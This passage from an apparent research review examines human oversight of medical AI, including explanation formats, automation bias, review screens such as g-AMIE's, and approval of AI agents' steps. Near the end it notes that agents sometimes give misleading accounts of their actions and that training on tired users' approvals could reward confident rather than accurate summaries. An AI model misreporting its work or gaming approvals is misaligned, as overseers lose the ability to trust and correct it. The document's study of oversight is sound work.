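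The third study helps explain the other two. An explanation that takes as long to understand as the original problem saves no effort, so a busy person may ignore it or take it as reassurance. Some designers therefore use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an output.

### Three explanation formats for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of an explanation matters. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked them to type a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, with its mistakes left in: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification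 for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Output | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

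The ranges arise because the researchers counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. The table shows that radiologists who saw this reasoning followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw only a single diagnosis. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of the researchers work, warns in its news release that both short answers and unexplained lists can create misplaced confidence, but the experiment supports this only for lists.

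The model was also correct in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. Since radiologists followed correct advice about nine times out of ten, that one extra case could explain up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups. Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But they found no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats. They point out that this second check excludes cases where the AI's help made more difference.

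The list may have misled radiologists because, the researchers suggest, physicians who see five possible diagnoses may stop looking for others. The first diagnosis listed was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the correct one was lower on the list. Radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

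### Written explanations for patients and physicians

People without medical training may find it harder to question an explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to decide whether skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how much each format changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

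| Information with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with showing confidence only, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people kept relying on the AI in the same way, written explanations would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%, of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so written explanations raised overall accuracy even though they didn't help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

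Participants seemed to respond to the presence of reasons more than to their quality. When the AI was right, they trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, and the difference was more noticeable when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. The written explanations rarely invented symptoms, but they often applied vague criteria too readily. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. A layperson checking the image could easily have agreed.

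Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who were misled less by the AI's errors. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead researcher Orson Xu says the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. This is plausible, but the physicians had a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses in their own words. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. The researchers caution against comparing the two experiments directly.

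### AICare, a system that clinicians helped to design

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, which estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year or that a pregnant patient will give birth prematurely. Its developers worked on it with senior kidney specialists and obstetricians over six years. This is closer to what the proposal recommends than the explanations discussed above, none of which came from a long collaboration with the people who used them. The clinicians rejected a single risk score because it didn't show how the patient's condition had developed, so the team chose a model that could show risk as a curve over time, along with the measurements that influenced the estimate most.

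Sixteen clinicians then each assessed five cases with AICare and five with a static summary of the same patient data. With AICare, their average confidence was higher (3.71 against 3.29 on a five-point scale), and they reported less mental effort. The researchers compared accuracy for only eight of the clinicians. Those eight made 29 correct assessments out of 40 with AICare and 25 out of 40 with the summary (72.5% against 62.5%), a difference that could easily be chance (p=.619). The study therefore doesn't show whether the clinicians' greater confidence was justified.

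In screen recordings of 12 clinicians, the nine seniors checked the data more than the three juniors, inspecting points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average compared with 0.6. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among five seniors and fell from 73% to 60% among three juniors. These groups are too small for either change to mean much, but Zhu and colleagues worry that junior clinicians could come to accept such a system's output passively.

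The interviews suggest how clinicians tested the explanations. One lost trust when the system's text mentioned digestive disease, which was not in the patient's record. Another usually focused on albumin and potassium, and said the system's emphasis on sodium and a hormone had broadened her thinking. Clinicians who judge an explanation by what they already know can catch implausible errors, but they may still accept plausible ones or reject a correct prediction because its reasons are unfamiliar.

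The comparison was with a plain data summary, so it can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. It also can't show what the clinicians' six years of involvement added, because nobody tested a version designed without them.

### Letting people adjust the output

Participation can also change how people use a model by giving them more control over it. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. They knew nothing about how it reached those predictions, so the experiment did not show whether transparency could have the same effect.

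Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task and added transparency. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, and earned more for accurate predictions. A model could help them, and they knew that it was off by 80 bikes on average. It calculated its prediction by adding up separate contributions:

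predicted rentals = baseline + *f*₁(temperature) + *f*₂(time of day) + … + *f*₆(weather)

For example, the model might start at 190 bikes, add 120 for a warm afternoon and subtract 60 for rain, giving 250. Only half of the participants saw graphs of these contributions, which showed how the model worked.

In the main comparison, 180 people decided, before making 20 predictions, whether to use the model for all of them. Some would have to accept its predictions unchanged, while others could adjust each one by up to 50 bikes. Of those who could make adjustments, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't (p=.003). Transparency made little difference to this choice. Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't (p=.724).

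This doesn't prove that transparency has no effect. Participants who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bikes compared with 116, but the difference wasn't significant. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would need 1,289 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably. Participants saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them. The graphs described the model in general and didn't explain individual predictions.

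Letting people adjust the predictions improved accuracy as well as use. The average error was 110 bikes for people who could make adjustments and 128 for those who couldn't. If the model's own error was about 80 in both groups, the people who couldn't adjust it and chose not to use it must have been off by about 179 on average. If we apply these same errors to the group that could make adjustments, where more people chose the model, the expected error is about 106, close to the actual 110. Greater use of the model is therefore enough to explain the improvement, even if the adjustments themselves didn't help.

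A third group of 100 participants always saw the model's prediction and could change it freely. Their average error was 100 bikes, which was worse than if they had left the predictions unchanged. But 68 participants in the study did beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions.

### Control over how the model is built

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared letting people change the information that went into a model, influence how it was built (for example by choosing the learning algorithm), or adjust its output. According to *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2024), people were less reluctant to use the algorithm when they could influence how it was built or adjust its output, but not when they could only change its inputs. In the hospital, a nurse who corrects a pulse reading is changing an input, while a committee member who helps choose between two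 models is influencing how the model is built.

Kornowicz and Thommes ran an experiment on the choice of a model's input variables, which domain experts often influence. The 216 participants judged medical cases and predicted football results. They gave an answer, saw a model's advice and could then revise their answer. About half chose whether experts, an algorithm or both together should select the model's variables. The rest received one of these three types of model at random.

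When participants could choose who selected the model's variables, they most often preferred experts and an algorithm working together, followed by experts alone and then the algorithm alone. But those who received a model at random relied equally on all three kinds, and letting people choose did not change how much they relied on the model. Participants relied more on the advice in the medical task than in the football task, regardless of who had selected the variables.

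This result counts against the idea that staff will follow a model more just because it had expert input. That may be a good thing if the model is poor. But Kornowicz and Thommes measured how much people relied on the advice, not whether they relied on it in the right cases. Their participants also hadn't worked with the experts or learned from them where the model might fail.

### Acceptance is not evidence of good judgement

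Other research suggests that having a say can make people more receptive to advice. According to Kornowicz and Thommes, Kawaguchi found that workers were more open to advice that took account of their own predictions, and Köbis and Mossink found less aversion to AI when it incorporated participants' opinions. Burton and colleagues argue that even an illusion of autonomy could reduce aversion.

Having a say can lead people to use a model more, whether the model is good or bad, which is a problem for the proposal to involve users in governance. A hospital might consult its nurses, see them use the risk score more and conclude that consultation had improved their judgement. Suppose the bicycle model had been off by 250 bikes on average, while people working alone were still off by 179. If the same shares of people had chosen the model, their average error before any adjustments would have been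 about 215 bikes in the group that couldn't make changes and 231 in the group that could, because more people in the second group would have used the bad model.

Human adjustments can also make a good model's predictions less accurate. Bohlen and colleagues cite a study by Sele and Chugunova (2024) on adding a human to the loop, and its title describes the result as "increasing uptake, but decreasing accuracy".

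Hospitals sometimes need their staff to use a model more. According to Bjelogrlic and colleagues, Cabitza and colleagues (2026) found that people who received second opinions from AI ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. If a silent trial has shown that a model is more accurate than the staff, getting them to use it more could help patients. The trial provides the evidence for this, since the staff's willingness to use the model doesn't show that it is accurate.

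### What a trial of participation would have to measure

Supporters of participation can reply that its purpose is to teach people where a model fails, and the experiments so far hardly test this. Participants in the experiments saw explanations of single outputs or a general description of the model. None spent months reviewing its errors with the developers, where they could have learned, for example, that the seven o'clock risk score often relies on readings from the night before.

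General training is probably not a good substitute, because a warning that AI makes mistakes gives a nurse no specific reason to doubt a particular score. Bjelogrlic and colleagues report that AI-literacy training did not eliminate automation bias in a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues.

If participation teaches nurses about this specific weakness, it should change their behaviour in some cases but not in others:

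| Case | Expected effect on nurses who know about the old readings |
|---|---|
| Seven o'clock score, wrong because of old readings | They check more often and reject it more often |
| Seven o'clock score, right despite old readings | They check more often but still follow it |
| Afternoon score, wrong for an unrelated reason | Little or no change |
| Afternoon score, right | Little or no change |

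A trial would have to measure how often nurses accept and reject both good and bad scores. If participation led them to reject more of both, it would have made them more sceptical, and if it led them to accept more of both, more trusting. In either case, they would not have learned to tell good scores from bad ones.

The second row matters because nurses who rejected every seven o'clock score would catch all the wrong ones but also reject all the right ones. If ten of 100 seven o'clock scores are wrong, they would reject 90 right ones. Taking a fresh pulse could help nurses tell the right scores from the wrong ones, so the researchers should record whether nurses took one as well as what they decided.

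To test whether participation itself improves reliance, researchers could randomly assign wards to three groups. Nurses in the first would review errors with developers and physicians, and those in the second would receive a one-page list of the faults the first group found. Those in the third would spend as much time on a general AI course as the first group spent on reviews. If the first two groups did equally well, the hospital could include only a few people in the reviews and send everyone else the list. The researchers should also test nurses on the first group's wards who missed the reviews, since most people who use the score will never attend one.

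Nurses would also have to judge some comparable cases without seeing the score, to separate its influence from the errors they would make anyway. Trust ratings would be useful only alongside these decisions.

Such a trial would need to be large. Suppose nurses normally follow 50% of wrong scores, and participation reduces this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions about wrong scores in each group would have to be about

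*n* = 7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

If one score in ten is wrong, each group would have to make about 3,850 decisions in total. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same nurse tend to be alike. Researchers could use simulated cases with more errors to make the trial smaller, but frequent errors would make nurses more alert than they are on a normal shift.

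The researchers should repeat the test some months later, and again after any change to the model or how staff record data. If staff start entering readings on time, a nurse who still distrusts the seven o'clock score will reject more correct scores than before.

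## Designing the point at which a person reviews an output

A nurse who knows that the seven o'clock score may rest on old readings can use that knowledge only if the review provides time to take the pulse again, a screen that shows how old the readings are, and a way to act on the result. Whoever designs the review decides which outputs a person checks, what that person sees, whether they judge the case before seeing the model's answer, how long they have, and what they can do about an error. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which examines errors that clinicians and language models share, notes that guidance on clinical AI rarely specifies where to place human oversight or how to tell whether it is working.

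### Which outputs to review

If a person has to review every output, they may not have time to check each one properly. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day and the model produces 400 outputs a day, which leaves 54 seconds for each. If a real check takes four minutes because the reviewer has to open the patient's record, they have time for only 90.

Suppose also that 20 of the 400 outputs are wrong, that a quick look detects 30% of errors and that a full check detects 80%. (All these rates are invented.) The hospital could spend the same six hours on full checks of 80 outputs that seem risky and 10 chosen at random from the rest. If the 80 risky outputs contain 14 of the errors, the two policies compare like this:

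| | Quick look at all 400 | Full check of 80 selected and 10 random outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 6 | About 11 |
| Errors the reviewer looked at but missed | 14 | About 3 |
| Errors nobody looked at | 0 | About 6 |

The advantage depends on choosing outputs that are more likely than average to contain errors. If all 90 outputs were picked at random, they would contain 4.5 errors on average and the reviewer would find 3.6, fewer than with a quick look at everything. The 80 selected outputs need to contain about 7 of the 20 errors to match the quick look, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

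Selective review also limits the damage from wrong rejections. Suppose the reviewer rejects 5% of the correct outputs they review. On yes/no questions, quickly reviewing every output would then fix 6 errors and create 19 new ones. Fully checking 90 outputs would fix about 11 and create about 4.

A hospital could select outputs for review by how serious an error would be, how uncertain the model is, or whether the case belongs to a group where the model often fails. The third method depends on knowledge from experts and users. For example, a physician can ask for a review of every low score given to a patient taking heart drugs that keep the pulse steady, even if the model is confident. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* adds that a second reader improves safety only if they fail on different cases from the first. A nurse who doesn't know about the drugs may, like the model, treat the steady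 pulse as a sign of low risk, so these cases should go to someone who knows about the drugs.

The ten random outputs find few errors themselves, about one every six or seven days. Their purpose is to show whether the selection is missing something. One day's sample is far too small for this. If a reviewer finds no errors in *n* random outputs, the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is

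1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a reviewer checks 10 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. For 300 outputs, collected over 30 days, that limit falls to 1%, assuming that the checks catch every error. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the scholar Price to rely much more on this kind of sampling. Developers and regulators would test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts would spot-check or audit random samples once it is on the market. This would save clinicians' time, but an audit may reveal an error only after it has affected a patient.

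*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) points out that medical chatbots already follow different rules about what a person reviews. With Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, passes on to nurse-midwives only the questions it can't answer. ASHABot's rule takes up far less of the experts' time, but a confident wrong answer can reach the health worker without review.

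### A review screen designed with physicians

Vedadi and colleagues, mostly at Google, built g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text but isn't allowed to give them a diagnosis or personal treatment advice. A second AI program checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, g-AMIE drafts a medical note and a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps. A physician reviews both and decides whether to send the message. The researchers call this asynchronous oversight because the physician doesn't have to be present during the interview.

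Ten outpatient physicians, with between 6 and more than 30 years of experience, helped design the review screen in one-hour video interviews. Each physician described how they made decisions, spent 20 minutes designing an ideal screen and then explained the design. All ten wanted a SOAP note, a standard format that separates what the patient reports (subjective), measurements (objective), likely diagnoses (assessment) and next steps (plan). They also wanted to read the full conversation and be able to edit every part of the note.

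The resulting "clinician cockpit" shows the conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested the arrangement in simulated consultations based on 60 scenarios. Actors played the patient in each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians could not give advice during the interview and had to write a note and a message afterwards. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the results on the new screen without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had done the interview. Independent physicians rated the quality of the work before and after this review.

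| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, according to an AI grader | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Favourable rating of overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

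g-AMIE did better than both groups of clinicians, but the reviewers added little to its diagnoses. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They improved the clinicians' diagnoses more often, which fits the earlier arithmetic: the more accurate the first answer, the harder it is to improve. The researchers note that regression to the mean could also explain part of this difference, since very good work has more room to get worse. The edits did improve g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up.

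Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The time saving is uncertain because the two studies involved different physicians and cases. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' work, probably because its notes were longer.

The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, but they seem to have missed other problems. In 43.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios, the independent physicians judged that the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. This figure can include harmful edits and differences of opinion as well as missed errors. Reviewers sometimes edited a note for billing or for another clinician, while the raters may have had a different reader in mind.

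Omissions may be especially hard to catch. On average, g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs listed for a scenario, more than either group of clinicians. A reviewer who noticed a missing question couldn't ask the patient directly and had to request a follow-up consultation. In one case, g-AMIE left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could discover this only by comparing the note with the conversation.

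The researchers later interviewed seven of the reviewers, who liked the familiar format but found editing mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote long paragraphs where they wanted bullet points. Besides sending the message or requesting a follow-up, they wanted options such as calling the patient, ordering a test or sending an ambulance. Some problems became clear only when physicians used the screen. In the design interviews, for example, physicians had asked to be able to edit everything, but editing turned out to be tiring and did not reliably improve the result.

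Nobody compared the cockpit with a screen that engineers had designed alone, so the study doesn't show how much the physicians' involvement contributed. The consultations were text-only and used actors, and the reviewers had no training in the task. The human clinicians were also following an unfamiliar procedure, so the comparison probably underestimates them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

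### Training people to doubt the model, or warning them about particular answers

AI-literacy training did not eliminate automation bias in the study by Qazi and colleagues, so reviewers may need something more specific, such as a warning beside answers that are likely to be wrong.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a randomized trial of such a warning. The 72 physicians, all of whom had received AI training, each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

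Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be small or quite large. Both groups had AI training, which suggests that other remedies can help even after training.

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which helped. The difference in overall scores also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones. Half of the recommendations were wrong, a much higher rate than a hospital would accept, and warnings are most useful when there are many errors to find.

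The lights would also be less useful if the rating models made the same mistakes as ChatGPT. If all three had learned the same outdated dose of a drug, for example, a wrong prescription would get a green light, and the physician might then be less likely to question it than if there had been no light. A hospital could test for this by measuring how often the light is green when the recommendation is wrong.

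### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the model's is a common form of cognitive forcing. It should stop them from anchoring on the model's answer and make them examine the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) provided some of the best-known evidence for cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar.

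Some participants worked without AI. Others immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation, and some of them also saw the AI's confidence. The remaining participants used one of three cognitive forcing designs. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a hospital that chose its software by staff satisfaction might reject the most effective version. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't. The participants were members of the public choosing ingredients, with much less relevant knowledge and less at stake than a physician.

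Results from medicine are less encouraging. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors in a 2014 trial that Sherbino and colleagues ran with medical students. Two newer trials tested whether clinicians should judge a case before or after seeing an AI's answer.

The first, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs, point out where the two disagreed and criticise both. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other answered first and could revise after seeing it.

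Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance (p=.22), and the study was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (p=.026). The AI alone averaged 87%, so being influenced by its answer would usually have helped.

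Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI could anchor on the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the physician's answers, but it still seemed to copy some of them. A physician could mistake this overlap for independent confirmation. Software could prevent this by generating the AI's answer before receiving the physician's, then hiding it until the physician has answered.

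The second trial tested what happens when a reliable system starts to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. It was right about 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. The pictures shown with the last ten sounds came from different recordings, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

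Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. The others saw the AI's answer first. Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. All their other answers matched the AI's wrong answer. Scores varied so widely that a difference of this size in one block could be chance, so it doesn't show that judging first does harm.

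Before they saw the AI's answer, participants who judged first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so fatigue doesn't explain why they did worse after seeing it. But they became less confident in their own judgement, and this confidence declined sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed.

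The study describes its participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians. They knew only each patient's age group and sex and where on the chest the recording was made, so they lacked information such as vital signs. Real systems may also fail less completely than this one did. Still, the results show that a person can form an independent opinion and then abandon it, so a first answer is useful only if the person is willing to defend it.

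First answers may be more useful to the hospital as a record. Suppose physicians working alone are right about 75% of heart sounds and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 96% of the time, they will disagree with it in 27% of cases. If its accuracy falls to 60%, they will disagree in 45%. Over 400 cases, disagreements would rise from about 108 to 180. Someone looking at the totals would easily notice this, even if no individual physician did. The real change would be smaller if physicians and the AI found the same sounds difficult. The hospital wouldn't need a first answer for every case, because a random sample could provide the same warning.

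### How long a review takes

In Everett and colleagues' trial, cases took longer on average when the physician answered before the AI (688 seconds) than when the AI answered first (631 seconds). The difference wasn't significant, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. Based on the averages with all participants included, a physician could complete about 31 cases in six hours when answering first and 34 when the AI answered first.

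Even short delays add up when there are many outputs. A 30-second wait before each of 400 outputs would take up 3 hours and 20 minutes of the six-hour day. The hospital could ask for a first answer or impose a wait only in the cases selected for a full check.

More time doesn't guarantee a better review, because people also need something to check the output against. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked and still followed many wrong answers from the AI. A nurse can use four minutes to take a pulse, but someone who has only the same recording as the AI may hear the same ambiguous sound again.

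A hospital can estimate how long a proper check takes by watching staff review a sample of real outputs, including difficult ones. If a check takes four minutes and the timetable allows 54 seconds, telling staff to be more careful won't solve the problem. The hospital has to review fewer outputs, assign more people or make each check quicker.

### Editing, rejecting, escalating and stopping

Reviewers also need a useful way to respond when they find an error. Editing works when an output is mostly right, such as a message with one wrong dose. But the g-AMIE results show that an edit can damage a good output. The system could keep the original version and show the edit to a second person if it affects a diagnosis or a drug. A second check would probably waste time if only the wording changed.

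A reviewer who rejects an output still has to make the original decision. If accepting takes one click and rejecting means writing a new plan, a tired reviewer has a reason to accept. Designers can make rejection easier by letting the reviewer record a short reason and pass the case to whoever would have handled it without the model.

Escalation sends a case to someone with more knowledge or authority, who also needs time to review it. If the reviewer escalates 9 of 90 cases and each takes a senior physician 15 minutes, the hospital needs another 2 hours and 15 minutes of that physician's day. Without this time, escalated cases will wait in a queue while patients may be getting worse.

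A reviewer may need to stop a single interaction immediately, as the general practitioners supervising Mo can do by taking over a conversation. Somebody must also be able to switch off the whole system if it starts to fail. The heart-sound experiment suggests that hospitals shouldn't rely on individual physicians to notice such a failure. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect it because they can monitor many cases at once.

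They also offer two standards for successful oversight: people using the AI should be more accurate than the AI alone, or at least as accurate as people working without it. In the first ten answers of their experiment, participants using the AI missed the first standard, since they were right 81% of the time and the AI was right 90% of the time. Later, when the AI was failing, participants met the first standard but not the second, because they did better than the AI but worse than people had done unaided. A hospital could choose a standard before launch and pause the system if it isn't met.

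### Approving the steps of an AI agent

Limited review time becomes a bigger problem with AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps towards a goal and choose many of those steps themselves. For example, a hospital's agent for rescheduling clinic appointments reads patients' records, finds free times, changes bookings and sends letters, and may ask a member of staff for permission at several points. That person has to judge the agent's actions as well as its answers, often before their consequences are clear.

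*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make effective oversight very difficult. Users have to pursue their own goals while approving the agent's steps, checking their accuracy and anticipating the consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than people can read them. After many harmless requests, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. The paper's sources for this include a post by the AI developer Anthropic that describes a new mode for its coding agent as "a safer way to skip permissions".

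Mitchell and colleagues also worry about developers using approvals to train or evaluate agents. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer treats the approval as evidence that the plan was good, training could favour confident summaries over accurate ones. Later users would find errors even harder to notice. Routine approvals could also contribute to deskilling.

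This position paper argues from existing research and doesn't test its argument in a new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from users' accounts of losing concentration. It also cites research in which experienced software developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what the agent would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed automated tests. These shortcuts save time and may often work, so the research doesn't show that people always oversee agents badly.

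Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise. They agree that better explanations and records would help, but think organisations also need to change people's workloads and incentives.

They recommend letting an agent act alone within set limits and requiring explicit approval only before consequential actions. If the appointment agent makes 200 requests a day and a member of staff has 30 minutes to answer them, each request gets nine seconds. If only five involve something serious or hard to undo, such as cancelling an urgent scan, and the agent asks only about those, the same half hour allows six minutes for each. The person could open the record, see why the patient needs the scan and call the clinic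 if anything is unclear.

The objection is that some errors will pass unseen. The agent may open the wrong patient's record at an early step, which seems harmless because opening a record changes nothing. Many steps later, it asks to send a letter that is well written and has the right name at the top but contains another patient's appointment. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a task with 50 steps also has about a 40% chance of at least one error. The designers have to decide in advance which actions are serious, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do.

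Asking about every step would prevent these errors only if people read the requests properly, which is unlikely at nine seconds each. There is a stronger case for asking for fewer approvals and checking the remaining steps in other ways. Software can confirm that the patient number on a letter matches the record, and the hospital can make bookings easy to reverse. Staff can review a random sample of the steps that nobody approved. If an action is irreversible and no automatic check exists, the agent should still ask for approval, even if this interrupts people more often.

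Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. For the appointment agent, the reviewer might see a list of one clinic's old and new bookings. Two patients in the same slot would be easier to notice in this list than when approving each booking separately. This approach works only if the agent can prepare the changes without carrying them out. The list should come from the system's record of the agent's actions, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did.

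A hospital could check whether people still examine the requests by measuring how long they spend on them and whether they take longer over complicated ones. Mitchell and colleagues propose such measurements but warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use them to judge employees' performance. Staff who knew they had to spend six minutes on each request could also leave it open on the screen for that long without reading it, then click "approve".

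## Who is consulted, who decides and what the law requires

If a nurse has nine seconds to approve each request, other people probably set that limit and the workload, designed the screen and decided what staff may do about an error. The nurse's role in those decisions could range from hearing about them afterwards to being able to stop them.

### Degrees of participation

Suppose the hospital wants to raise its alert threshold from 10 to 30. The nurses could have any of these roles:

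| Role | What happens | What nurses who disagree can do |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The hospital announces the new threshold and explains it | Complain afterwards |
| Consulted | A committee asks for the nurses' views before it decides | Give reasons, which the committee may ignore |
| Voting | Two nurses sit on a nine-member committee that decides by majority | Win if enough other members agree with them |
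| Able to veto | The threshold can't change without the nurses' consent | Stop the change |

A vote gives a small group little power when the other members tend to agree with each other. If five of the other seven members favour the new threshold, the two nurses can't stop it. If each of the seven has an 80% chance of favouring it, independently of the others, they will have enough votes to pass it without the nurses about 85% of the time, and the nurses' votes can change the result only about 14% of the time.

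A veto solves this problem, but nurses might use it to block a threshold that would add to their work, even if it would help patients. The hospital could limit the veto to what nurses know best, such as how many alerts a shift can handle.

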